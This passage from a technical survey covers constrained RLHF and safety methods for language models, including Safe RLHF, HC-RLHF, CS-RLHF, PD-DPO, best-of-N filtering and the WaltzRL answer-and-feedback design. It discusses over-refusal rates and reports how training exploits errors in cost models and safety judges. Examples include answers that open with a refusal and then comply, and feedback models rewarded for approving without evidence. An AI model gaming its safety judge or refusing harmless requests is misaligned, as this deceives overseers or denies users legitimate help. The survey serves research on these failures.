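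−ln σ(C(a) − C(b)) − ln σ(sₐ·C(a)) − ln σ(s_b·C(b))

Here s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term teaches the model to rank the answers, and it depends only on the difference between their scores. The other two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, which makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful. Suppose both answers are safe and score −1 and −3. The ranking term is about 0.13 and the total loss is about 0.49. If both scores rise by 3, the ranking term stays the same, but the total loss rises to 2.95.

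Ideally, every answer to every prompt would score at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. This is much weaker. If four in five answers score −5 and the fifth scores +5, the average is −3, although a fifth of the answers are harmful. Lowering d reduces the share of harmful answers only indirectly.

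Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a Lagrange multiplier, as in the first section. The reward and cost models are trained beforehand and stay fixed during this stage. Dai and colleagues ran this sequence three times, each time collecting new labels for the current language model's answers and training new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also attacked the language model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added them to the data.

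Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%, according to crowdworkers. On the usual Elo scale, the final model's ratings imply that people would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

This improvement came from the whole process, including the new prompts and labels. To test the multiplier itself, Dai and colleagues compared it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still rated Safe RLHF higher.

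### When the cost model is wrong

The cost models ranked only about three-quarters of the test pairs correctly. They correctly classified 96% of answers as safe or harmful in the first round, but this fell to about 85% in the second and third.

The circuit example from the first section illustrates the effect of such errors. Suppose the meter reads 0.5 too low. Training settles when the reading is 3, so the machines draw 2.25 and 1.25, and their true total of 3.5 exceeds the limit of 3. The multiplier settles at 1.5 instead of 2. Nothing in the training record shows this violation, because the measured total satisfies the constraint.

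A constant error is easy to correct once someone has found it. Lowering the limit by 0.5 restores the right solution. Errors that depend on the components' behaviour are harder to fix, because training can exploit them. Suppose the meter registers only 80% of the first machine's power. The machines then settle at power levels of about 2.32 and 1.15, a true total of 3.46. With an accurate meter, each machine would use 1 unit less than if it were trained alone. Here the reductions are 0.68 for the first machine and 0.85 for the second, because each unit of the first machine's power adds only 0.8 to the meter reading. A language model can similarly drift towards kinds of harmful answer that the cost model underrates.

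Collecting new labels in each round helps with this, since people judge the current language model's answers. But the cost model is fixed within a round, so the language model can start to give answers unlike those the cost model was trained on.

### Testing the trained model on new prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses sampling error. Even with a perfect cost model, a developer can estimate the average cost only from a sample of answers, and the sample may look safer than the model really is. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final test and returns the trained model only if the test shows with high confidence that the average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep using the old model.

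For a limit of zero, the test requires:

average cost + t·s/√m ≤ 0

where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs and t depends on the required confidence. Suppose the average is −0.05, s is 2 and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error, which makes t about 1.28. With 4,000 answers, the left side is about −0.01 and the model passes. With 1,000 answers, it is about +0.03 and the same model fails. To make passing more likely, HC-RLHF also trains against a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

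According to the theorem, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model that exceeds the limit. The 10% refers to how often the procedure makes this mistake, not to the share of answers that are harmful. The theorem assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade safeguards, which would break this assumption.

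The guarantee covers only the learned score, and HC-RLHF weakens the link between that score and harm. Its cost model trains only on rankings, without the two terms that set the boundary between harmless and harmful answers at zero. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the rankings unchanged, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning. The scores could all be too low, and the final test would not detect it. The shift could also differ between prompts, because people compare only answers to the same prompt.

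In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. By itself, this shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, just under the 10% allowed. In another test, Chittepu and colleagues trained one model with each method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's more harmless for 46 and Safe RLHF's for 29, with 25 ties.

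### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replaced both the multiplier and the cost model. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses a fixed weight λ but applies the penalty only when the average cost is over the limit:

maximise E[R] − λ·max(0, E[C] − d)

This avoids some of the problems of ordinary fixed weights, which penalise cost even below the limit. In the circuit example, any λ of at least 2 gives the best safe solution, (2, 1). In the cosine example, where no ordinary weight worked, λ = 2 puts the minimum exactly at the limit. Gradient descent can still miss this minimum if x starts above about 63 degrees, because the updates then move x towards 90 degrees, far over the limit.

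The proof of the theorem about this penalty compares the optimiser's chosen policy with the best policy within the limit, which incurs no penalty. If the chosen policy exceeds the limit by v, its reward must be at least λv higher. When rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the difference is at most R_max, so v is at most R_max/λ. Setting λ to at least R_max/ε therefore keeps the violation within ε. But Pandit and colleagues allow rewards as low as −R_max, so the difference can be 2R_max and λ has to be twice as large as their theorem states.

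The required weight λ can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 10 and ε = 0.01, it must be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues instead choose a moderate λ by experiment and don't use R_max, so the theorem does not cover their trained models. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy. Although the paper's title includes the word "certifiable", even under that assumption the theorem limits only the average learned score.

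The new cost model may matter more than the penalty. Pandit and colleagues trained it on 2,500 answers that people labelled safe or unsafe, and used no rankings. The model gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, so very safe answers can't cancel out harmful ones as they can in Safe RLHF. If the average score is 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score above 0.5.

They argue that rankings can push safe answers into the harmful range. For k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k safety labels, so the rankings could overwhelm the labels. This does not follow from the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels every time it uses a pair, so the labels' weight grows along with the rankings'. If the rankings and labels are consistent and the model can score every answer separately, giving a safe answer a positive (harmful) score never reduces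 the loss. A real network can still make this mistake, but the cause would be the parameters it shares between answers.

The direct comparison with human judgements is more informative. Pandit and colleagues had both language models answer 1,000 prompts and both cost models score the answers. Experts then reviewed the answers that each cost model had marked safe.

| Answers from | Cost model | Marked safe | Experts agreed |
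|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 |

When either cost model marked an answer safe, experts agreed more than 90% of the time. But the two models differed greatly in how many safe answers they recognised. Safe RLHF's cost model rejected at least 628 answers that experts considered safe, all of them from Safe RLHF's own language model. Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to alarming keywords. For instance, the cost model penalised a refusal that described the requested act as dangerous and unethical. Such errors can make a language model less helpful without making it safer.

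These figures are hard to reconcile with the results of Dai and colleagues, whose cost models scored most of their final model's answers as safe. Different prompts may explain part of the gap. Pandit and colleagues also wrote the labelling rules for both their training data and their tests, which favours their own cost model.

On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as innocent ones, 106 of CS-RLHF's answers counted as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. But the answers were scored by the same CS-RLHF cost model that CS-RLHF had trained against. Human comparisons on 1,172 prompts showed a much smaller advantage. Counting ties as half a win, people preferred CS-RLHF's answers 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness.

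### Bringing people back into the multiplier update

The methods so far use a cost model to judge whether the language model is within its limit. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) proposed asking people to judge this instead. The multiplier can then track the actual requirement while the policy trains on something more convenient, as in the robot teams that shared one limit.

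Their method, PD-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF usually penalises a language model for moving away from its original version, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The best policy under this penalty is known:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

Changes in an answer's probability therefore show what reward would have produced them. DPO uses this relation to train the language model directly on people's choices.

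PD-DPO first trains one language model, π₁, for helpfulness alone. It then trains a second, π₂, on the harmlessness comparisons. If π₂ is the best policy for the reward minus λ times the cost, any two answers a and b satisfy:

λ·[C(a) − C(b)] = β·ln[π₁(a)/π₁(b)] − β·ln[π₂(a)/π₂(b)]

Suppose β = 1, λ = 2, and the cost of answer a is 1 higher than that of answer b. The second model must reduce the odds of answer a relative to answer b by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the first model gives answer a four times as often as answer b, the second should give it only about half as often as answer b.

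To update λ, PD-DPO samples answers from the current model, and several people judge whether each one is safe. If a share p of them call an answer unsafe, its estimated cost is ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero when they split evenly. PD-DPO then raises or lowers λ according to the average estimated cost over many answers.

Du and colleagues prove that the expected true cost exceeds its limit by at most an error that shrinks with more training rounds, more human labels and wider coverage of possible answers. Unlike the guarantees of HC-RLHF and CS-RLHF, this one concerns true harm, meaning the underlying cost that determines how people judge answers. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds, so the cost of any single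 round's policy may exceed the limit.

The bound is of little practical use for language models because it treats every combination of prompt and answer as a separate case and grows with the number of combinations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 pieces. A second version of the algorithm explores unfamiliar answers, which removes the need for wide initial coverage, but its bound also depends on the number of combinations.

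The experiments also skip collecting new human labels during training, the step that connects the method to true harm, because it is expensive. Du and colleagues instead either fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, or updated it using the cost model from Safe RLHF. They scored the results with an earlier Safe RLHF cost model. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the fixed versions with λ of 2 or more did better than almost all the alternatives, but worse than the final Safe RLHF model. Their main advantage is lower memory use, since PD-DPO trains two models instead of three and can run on a single processor.

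Two later papers study the theory. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a continuing sequence instead of a single answer, and proves that its algorithms converge to the best policy without fitting a reward model. Such methods may run slightly altered policies to collect human feedback. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires these altered policies to also satisfy the harmlessness constraints, with high probability, throughout training.

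### Measuring the safety classifier's own errors

Another approach is to accept that a safety classifier makes mistakes and measure how often. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of examples whose true labels are known. The framework uses the classifier's error rates on these examples to calculate the probability that an action is unsafe even though the classifier has passed it. It rejects any action for which this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If no action remains, it falls back on a safe default, such as stopping a robot or refusing to answer.

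Suppose 10% of a language model's answers are harmful, and the classifier passes 1% of the harmful answers and 95% of the safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passed answer is harmful is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0012

This probability is slightly too high for a threshold of 0.001. The framework can make the classifier stricter by adding a constant to its output, without retraining it. If the classifier then passes only 0.8% of harmful answers but still passes almost as many safe ones as before, the probability falls below the threshold.

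The framework trains the classifier on the same labelled examples it uses to measure error rates, which could make the measured rates too low. To compensate, it counts a harmful example as a potential mistake if any output close to the classifier's actual output would mark the example as harmless. The size of this safety margin depends on how well the examples cover the possible inputs. Kim and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the classifier's smoothness, a system that meets this stricter test also satisfies the original probability limit.

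This guarantee applies to true harm if the labels are correct, the examples represent real use and the developer knows how common unsafe cases are. But under the theorem, keeping both kinds of classification error below α may require a number of examples proportional to 1/α²ⁿ, where n is the number of input dimensions. With only ten dimensions, halving α could require about a million times as many examples.

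In a simulated navigation task, Kim and colleagues could generate ten million labelled examples. They defined an action as unsafe if the robot entered a hazard within the next 60 actions. With the framework at its strictest settings, the robot collided three times in ten million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 times under an ordinary multiplier method with similar reward. The simulator provided the true labels, so these figures count actual collisions in the simulation.

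The language experiment provides weaker evidence. A small model generated 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and the framework rejected those it classified as unsafe. The labels came from Safe RLHF's cost model rather than people. The framework kept violations below the chosen thresholds, but a violation here meant an answer that the cost model labeled harmful. If the cost model fails to detect some kind of harm, that error would affect both the classifier and the test.

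### Selecting answers that exploit the filter

Developers can also apply a safety constraint after training, by generating several answers and choosing one. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) keep the language model fixed and rank answers by reward minus λ times cost. In their theoretical problem, expected cost never rises as λ increases, so they can find the right λ by binary search on a small set of prompts. They treat the reward and cost models as given, so the constraint again applies only to the learned score.

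A common alternative uses the safety model as a filter. The system generates N answers, discards those the filter rejects and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can turn rare filter errors into common failures. Generating more answers makes it more likely that a harmful one passes the filter, and selecting for reward can favour that answer.

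Suppose 1% of all generated answers are harmful, pass the filter and receive higher rewards than any safe answer. If the system generates N answers, it returns one of these harmful answers whenever at least one appears, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. This probability rises from 1% for a single answer to 63% for 100 and 99% for 500, even though the filter's error rate stays the same.

This depends on how often safe and harmful answers each receive very high rewards, so it can happen even if harmful answers don't always score higher. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and the harmful ones 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1 for harmful ones.

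Of 8,192 generated answers, about 3,200 safe ones and 80 harmful ones pass the filter. The best safe answer typically scores about 1.5, but the best harmful answer scores about 2.6, because the errors on harmful answers are larger and produce higher extremes. The harmful share of the returned answers rose from 2.3% with one generated answer to 99.96% with 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20, so the selected answers were less useful as well as less safe.

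Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of returning a harmful answer can approach 1 even if the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are tiny. So a developer can't infer the safety of the whole system from the filter's accuracy alone, and also needs to know how the reward model ranks the filter's mistakes.

The effect was smaller with a real language model. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harm. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the answers, and the reward model from Safe RLHF ranked them. A separate classifier served as the measure of true harm. Among prompts where at least one answer passed the filter, the system returned a harmful answer 9.1% of the time with one generated answer and 13.4% with 256.

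With a different reward model, the rate fell to 6.8% instead. The answers and filter decisions were identical, so the ranking caused the difference. With 256 answers, only 1.6% of prompts had no safe answer to choose. In the other failures, a harmful answer outranked a safe one, which happened for 11.7% of prompts with the Safe RLHF reward model and 5.3% with the alternative.

One likely reason is that Safe RLHF's reward model was trained on helpfulness rankings that ignored harm, so a detailed answer to a dangerous request can earn a high reward, as in the serial killer example. Judging helpfulness and harm separately made the labels more consistent, but it also means the reward model provides little protection when the safety model fails.

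As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose a method that gives higher-reward answers a greater chance of selection but limits how far the final probabilities can move from those of the original answers that passed the filter. This bounds the harmful share at a level that doesn't grow with N. The method can't remove harmful answers that have already passed the filter, and it isn't always safer than choosing the highest-reward answer. With the alternative reward model, it returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for choosing the highest-reward answer.

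The theorem about large N applies to answers generated independently and filtered once. It does not cover training against a cost model, where the language model changes in response to the scores. Wachi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly steering generation towards high scores may amplify errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

### Learning the constraint from behaviour

A system can also infer a constraint from demonstrations. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) assumes that if an expert avoids an action that would earn more reward, the action is probably forbidden. For example, a person clearing a table could finish faster by throwing the plates into the sink, but doesn't.

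Their method is a game between two players. One proposes the constraint that the learner's past policies violate most compared with the expert. The other trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while violating that constraint no more than the expert does. The method returns the constraint that performs best on further demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues prove that some constraint found during the game leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's violation of the true constraint, which nobody has written down, exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks with more rounds. The guarantee requires the true constraint to be among the candidates and the task's reward to be known. Even then, the policy may be only as safe as the expert.

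Given demonstrations of only one task, the method may forbid everything the expert didn't do. A robot trained only on demonstrations of making toast might treat opening the dishwasher as unsafe. Demonstrations of several tasks in the same kitchen help distinguish forbidden actions from unnecessary ones. But identifying the constraint exactly can take as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of states and actions. Even a small problem with 100 states and four actions could require 400 policies.

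Some robots learn a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, including how dangerous they would be. A planner chooses among the predicted futures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of this work, *Towards Safe World Models*, that planners can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If a robot's world model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, a route through it may look like the shortest safe path. Filtering the predicted routes by danger would not help, because the same error makes the predicted danger too low.

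## Two language models trained together: one answers, one reviews

The filters in the previous section could only accept or reject a whole answer. They discarded a long, useful answer if one paragraph was dangerous, and they let through refusals of harmless questions. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the filter with a second language model that explains what to change. Its method, WaltzRL, trains an answering model and a feedback model together and then deploys both. It aims to reduce both the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, and over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests.

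### One exchange

In one example, a user asks for legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the answering model refuses. The feedback model reads the question and the refusal, then writes its reasoning, true-or-false labels for "unsafe" and "over-refusal", and a comment for the answering model. Here it labels the answer an over-refusal and suggests describing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms. The answering model receives only the comment and writes a new answer that follows the suggestion.

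If both labels are false, the user gets the first answer unchanged. The experiments allowed at most one revision.

### The two rewards

During training, WildGuard, a published safety classifier, judges the answers. The answering model gets a reward of 1 if its answer is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. It trains on a mixture of first answers and revised ones, so it learns both to answer well on the first try and to use the reviewing model's comments.

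The feedback model earns an improvement reward, which is the answering model's reward after the feedback minus its reward before. It has three possible values:

- **+1:** a bad answer became good.
- **0:** the answer stayed good, stayed bad, or went to the user without revision.
- **−1:** a good answer became bad.

The feedback model's full reward is:

0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format

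The label term is 1 if both of the feedback model's labels match WildGuard's, and 0 otherwise. The format term is 1 if a program can read the output.

Training has two stages. Stage 1 freezes the answering model and trains only the feedback model on 10,000 prompts, half of them attacks and half harmless requests that sound dangerous. Stage 2 trains both models on another 10,000 prompts and drops the separate label reward (the 0.25 term), because most first answers are good by then and a feedback model could collect most of that reward by approving everything. *PROVE* (2026) analyzes the same incentive for models that check one another's work. If only a correct verdict is rewarded, accepting without evidence earns more reward than rejecting whenever the other model is right more than half the time.

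The table shows the feedback model's reward in each case, assuming a readable format.

| First answer | Labels | Revised answer | Improvement | Stage 1 reward | Stage 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Correct | Good | +1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Correct | Bad | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bad | Wrong problem flagged | Good | +1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Correct | None | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Wrong | Good | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
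| Good | Wrong | Bad | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The third row shows why the improvement reward has to depend on correct labels. Suppose the feedback model calls an unsafe answer an over-refusal, but its comment happens to fix the answer. Without the label condition, the feedback model would earn 0.75 in stage 2, the same as for a correct diagnosis. The labels, which decide when the feedback model intervenes, would then lose their meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the answering model frozen. The feedback became useful with or without the condition, but label accuracy was lower without it.

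The condition has a side effect that the paper doesn't mention. Feedback can spoil a good answer only if the feedback model has wrongly flagged it, and a wrong label sets the improvement term to zero. The −1 for spoiling a good answer therefore never counts. In stage 2, the feedback model earns 0.10 whether it leaves a good answer alone or flags it and makes it worse. Without the condition, the last row would be −0.55.

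### Results on Llama

Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for both roles. The table shows attack success averaged across three sets of harmful prompts and over-refusal averaged across two sets of harmless ones. The safeguard is Llama Guard 4, which replaces anything it classifies as unsafe with a refusal.

| System | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
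| Original model with safeguard | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One model trained alone, with safeguard | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two models, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Original model, stock comments based on the true labels | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| WaltzRL, answering model frozen | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, no improvement reward | 8.4% | 6.7% |

WaltzRL beat every baseline on both averages. The safeguard made a model trained alone safer but nearly doubled its over-refusal, while WaltzRL reduced both attack success and over-refusal. The attack average looks low partly because the original model already gave no unsafe answers on StrongREJECT, one of the three sets. On WildJailbreak, a harder set, attack success fell from 39.0% to 4.6%.

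Training had little effect on general ability. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, went from 68.0% to 68.1%, and the score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by one point. After training, the feedback model asked for a revision on 6.7% of ordinary requests, down from 42.6%.

### How much came from training the models together

When the answering model was frozen and only the feedback model was trained, attack success was 5.1% and over-refusal was 14.2%. Training the feedback model therefore produces most of the safety gain, and training the answering model as well mainly reduces over-refusal.

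But the frozen answering model in this comparison had no safety training from WaltzRL, so the gap could come from training that model rather than from the two models adapting to each other. This is plausible because one model trained alone already had its over-refusal down to 8.6% without any feedback. Zhang and colleagues don't report a cleaner test, which would train the answering model alone, freeze it, and then train a feedback model for it.

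The frozen version does show that the comments matter. It used the same answering model as the row with stock comments, where the model received a fixed sentence naming the problem identified by the true labels. The trained feedback model did better on both measures (5.1% against 7.0%, and 14.2% against 16.6%), even though its labels were often wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a reason before it will answer a question that looks risky.

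In a test of the improvement reward, replacing it with the reward of the revised answer more than doubled attack success, from 3.7% to 8.4%, while over-refusal fell slightly, from 7.6% to 6.7%. The paper calls this notably worse, which is true for safety, but the change also moved the system along the trade-off between successful attacks and over-refusal.

One likely reason for the loss of safety is that a good final answer is weak evidence of good feedback. *CAFE* (2026) describes this problem for a search agent trained together with a critic, where a search can succeed because of the steps before or after the feedback, even if the feedback was useless. To address this, it compares feedback from a successful run with feedback from a failed run that had reached the same point. Subtracting the earlier reward is a simpler way to separate the feedback model's contribution from the answering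 model's. The robot teams with a shared cost had the same credit assignment problem.

### A feedback model that is often wrong

After training, the feedback model's labels agreed with WildGuard's for 70.1% of answers on WildJailbreak and 60.6% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The untrained feedback model had agreed with WildGuard for 63.9% of answers on OR-Bench, although it was labelling a different model's answers.

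On OR-Bench, we estimate that about two-thirds of the answers the feedback model sent back had a wrong label, assuming it missed few unsafe answers. Its labels were wrong for 39.4% of all answers. When it approves a refusal by mistake, the user receives that refusal, so these mistakes can account for at most the 9.9% of prompts that the final system refused. The feedback model must therefore have sent back nearly 30% of all answers with a wrong label, out of the 43.1% it sent back in total.

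Most of them evidently did little harm, because the final answers were usually acceptable, but they do take time. Stage 2 also raised the intervention rate on OR-Bench from 29.9% to 43.1%, which fits a reward that no longer favours leaving good answers unchanged.

### A reward without a limit

WaltzRL handles safety only through the reward, with no cost limit or multiplier. An unsafe answer and an over-refusal both score zero, so the method treats giving instructions for a serious crime and refusing a harmless request as equally bad. The balance between the two in training depends on how many harmful and harmless prompts the developer includes.

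As with the fixed penalties in the first section, a developer who needs attack success below 2% cannot set that limit directly. The developer could instead penalise over-refusal at a fixed rate and put a multiplier on the share of answers that WildGuard classifies as unsafe.

### One judge for training and testing

Zhang and colleagues used WildGuard to produce the labels behind both models' rewards and to score the final attack success and over-refusal. As with CS-RLHF's jailbreak test in the previous section, an unsafe answer that WildGuard fails to flag counts as safe in both training and testing. The feedback model sometimes writes out an ideal answer word for word, so it could pass on wording that WildGuard happens to accept.

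The shared judge affects some comparisons more than others. The model trained alone had the same reward, so its results have the same bias. Llama Guard 4 is at a disadvantage because it was not trained to score well with WildGuard. The over-refusal figures are less affected, because the source of each prompt determines whether it is harmless and WildGuard only detects refusals.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested WildGuard as a reward for the same Llama model, without a feedback model. On existing answers that people had labelled harmful, WildGuard confidently passed 12.4%. They then trained the model on WildGuard's scores and used two other judges to measure the share of answers to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently passed by WildGuard. According to one judge, this share did not change. According to the other, it rose in both runs, significantly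 in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

Nobody checked those answers by hand, and automated judges can overcount harmful answers. In a separate audit of a model trained against a different judge, people confirmed harm in only 13.3% of the suspected misses. Training against WildGuard also reduced attack success on HarmBench, which uses its own classifier, from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs. So the large improvement in WaltzRL is probably real, but small differences between systems may partly reflect WildGuard's errors.

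A yes-or-no reward may make the problem worse. When Lee and colleagues switched another judge, Jev, from probabilities to yes-or-no rewards, the harm it confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. WaltzRL's reward is also yes-or-no, but it comes from a different judge.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the evaluator as well. It updates an attacker, a defender and the evaluator in turn, and the evaluator learns from the majority vote of several expert models. The reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful answer, so it treats harm as worse than refusal. Voting removes errors that the experts make independently, but safety classifiers often make the same errors. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, WildGuard missed 16 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. It would have missed about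 four if the two models' errors were independent.

### A repetition with images

In *A²Safe*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted WaltzRL to questions about images, where a harmless picture and a harmless question can be dangerous together. They compared it with other methods on a 4-billion-parameter model, using the same training data and evaluators.

| System | Average safety score | Harmless requests refused | Extra text generated |
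|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.60 | 27.00% | – |
| SafeGRPO (one model) | 99.21 | 24.33% | 8.9% |
| WaltzRL, adapted | 98.63 | 18.33% | 84.7% |
| A²Safe | 99.36 | 14.67% | 27.8% |

As in the main result, the adapted WaltzRL was safer than the original model and refused less. However, a single trained model scored slightly higher on average safety and generated far less extra text. Zhang and colleagues had compared their method's delay to an ordinary safeguard's, but a feedback model has to write out its reasoning about every answer, including those it approves.

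A²Safe keeps the improvement reward and adds a component that records evidence of danger in the image and question. A router then sends an answer for review only if risk or uncertainty is high. The reward measures improvement on a graded scale that includes correctness and helpfulness, and subtracts a penalty for computation. When the improvement reward was removed, refusals of harmless requests rose from 14.67% to 24.33%, and the average number of review rounds rose from 0.74 to 1.36. Removing it from WaltzRL had made that system less safe but slightly less prone to refuse, so both tests support rewarding improvement but differ on which error it prevents.

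### Cooperation or competition

The more common way to train two language models for safety is to set them against each other. An attacker rewrites prompts to provoke bad answers, a defender learns to resist, and the developer deploys only the defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained one model to play both roles in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A defender trained alone soon became almost perfect against a fixed set of attacks, but this did not generalize to new benchmarks. Training against a changing attacker produced more robust models.

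Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against the zero-sum form. If the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly, it can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, and the defender learns little from this. Their method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) favours the zero-sum form, arguing that it stabilises training and rules out solutions in which both sides' rewards rise together.

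The version of AdvGame closest to the method of Liu and colleagues changed both the form of the game and the sharing of parameters, so its results don't isolate the effect of either. On a Qwen model, it reduced attack success from 41.1% to 22.3% on WildJailbreak, but only from 16.8% to 14.9% on HarmBench. How the judge was used mattered more. In the full method, the judge picks the better of two answers. Scoring each answer separately, as WaltzRL does, raised attack success on HarmBench from 4.7% to 14.1%. Freezing the attacker raised it only to 5.1% on HarmBench but nearly doubled it on WildJailbreak, from 8.5% to 16.6%.

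Paulus and colleagues tested their defenders more severely than Zhang and colleagues tested WaltzRL. They scored the safety benchmarks with GPT-4o instead of the models that had judged training, and they ran attacks that adapt to the defender. The success rate of one such attack, PAIR, fell from 42.5% to 9.1% against Llama. Zhang and colleagues used only fixed, English-language attack prompts, and acknowledge that adaptive attacks are stronger. An attacker would have to get past both of WaltzRL's models, but no one has measured how hard that is.

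AdvGame's weakness is over-refusal. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts, the Llama defender's compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. We can't compare the two methods' attack success rates directly because they use different judges. The original Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 58.6% with GPT-4o as judge and 39.0% with WildGuard, though other test settings may differ too. The two designs could be combined, with an attacker supplying the prompts on which an answering model and a feedback model train together.

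Opposing rewards can also reduce over-refusal, even within one model. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward a model's private reasoning for exploring harmful readings of a request, up to a cap, and its final answer for being safe. The aim is to stop the model from refusing as soon as a request looks suspicious. When they applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole output, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and the model became less helpful on ordinary requests. Training became stable once the reasoning and the answer each received only their own reward.

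## Teams of language models trained by local updates and agreement

WaltzRL trains two language models for the roles they will play. Developers can build a team with less training by giving several copies of one aligned model different instructions. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how safe such teams are, then trained them without a central trainer.

The experiments used two kinds of team built from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One was a chain, in which a solver answers the user's question, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector repairs them and a decider writes the final answer. The other was a hierarchy, in which three analysers work separately and a synthesiser combines their results. On StrongREJECT, attack success was 59.1% for the model alone, 81.7% for the chain and 86.7% for the hierarchy, although every team member was the same aligned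 model.

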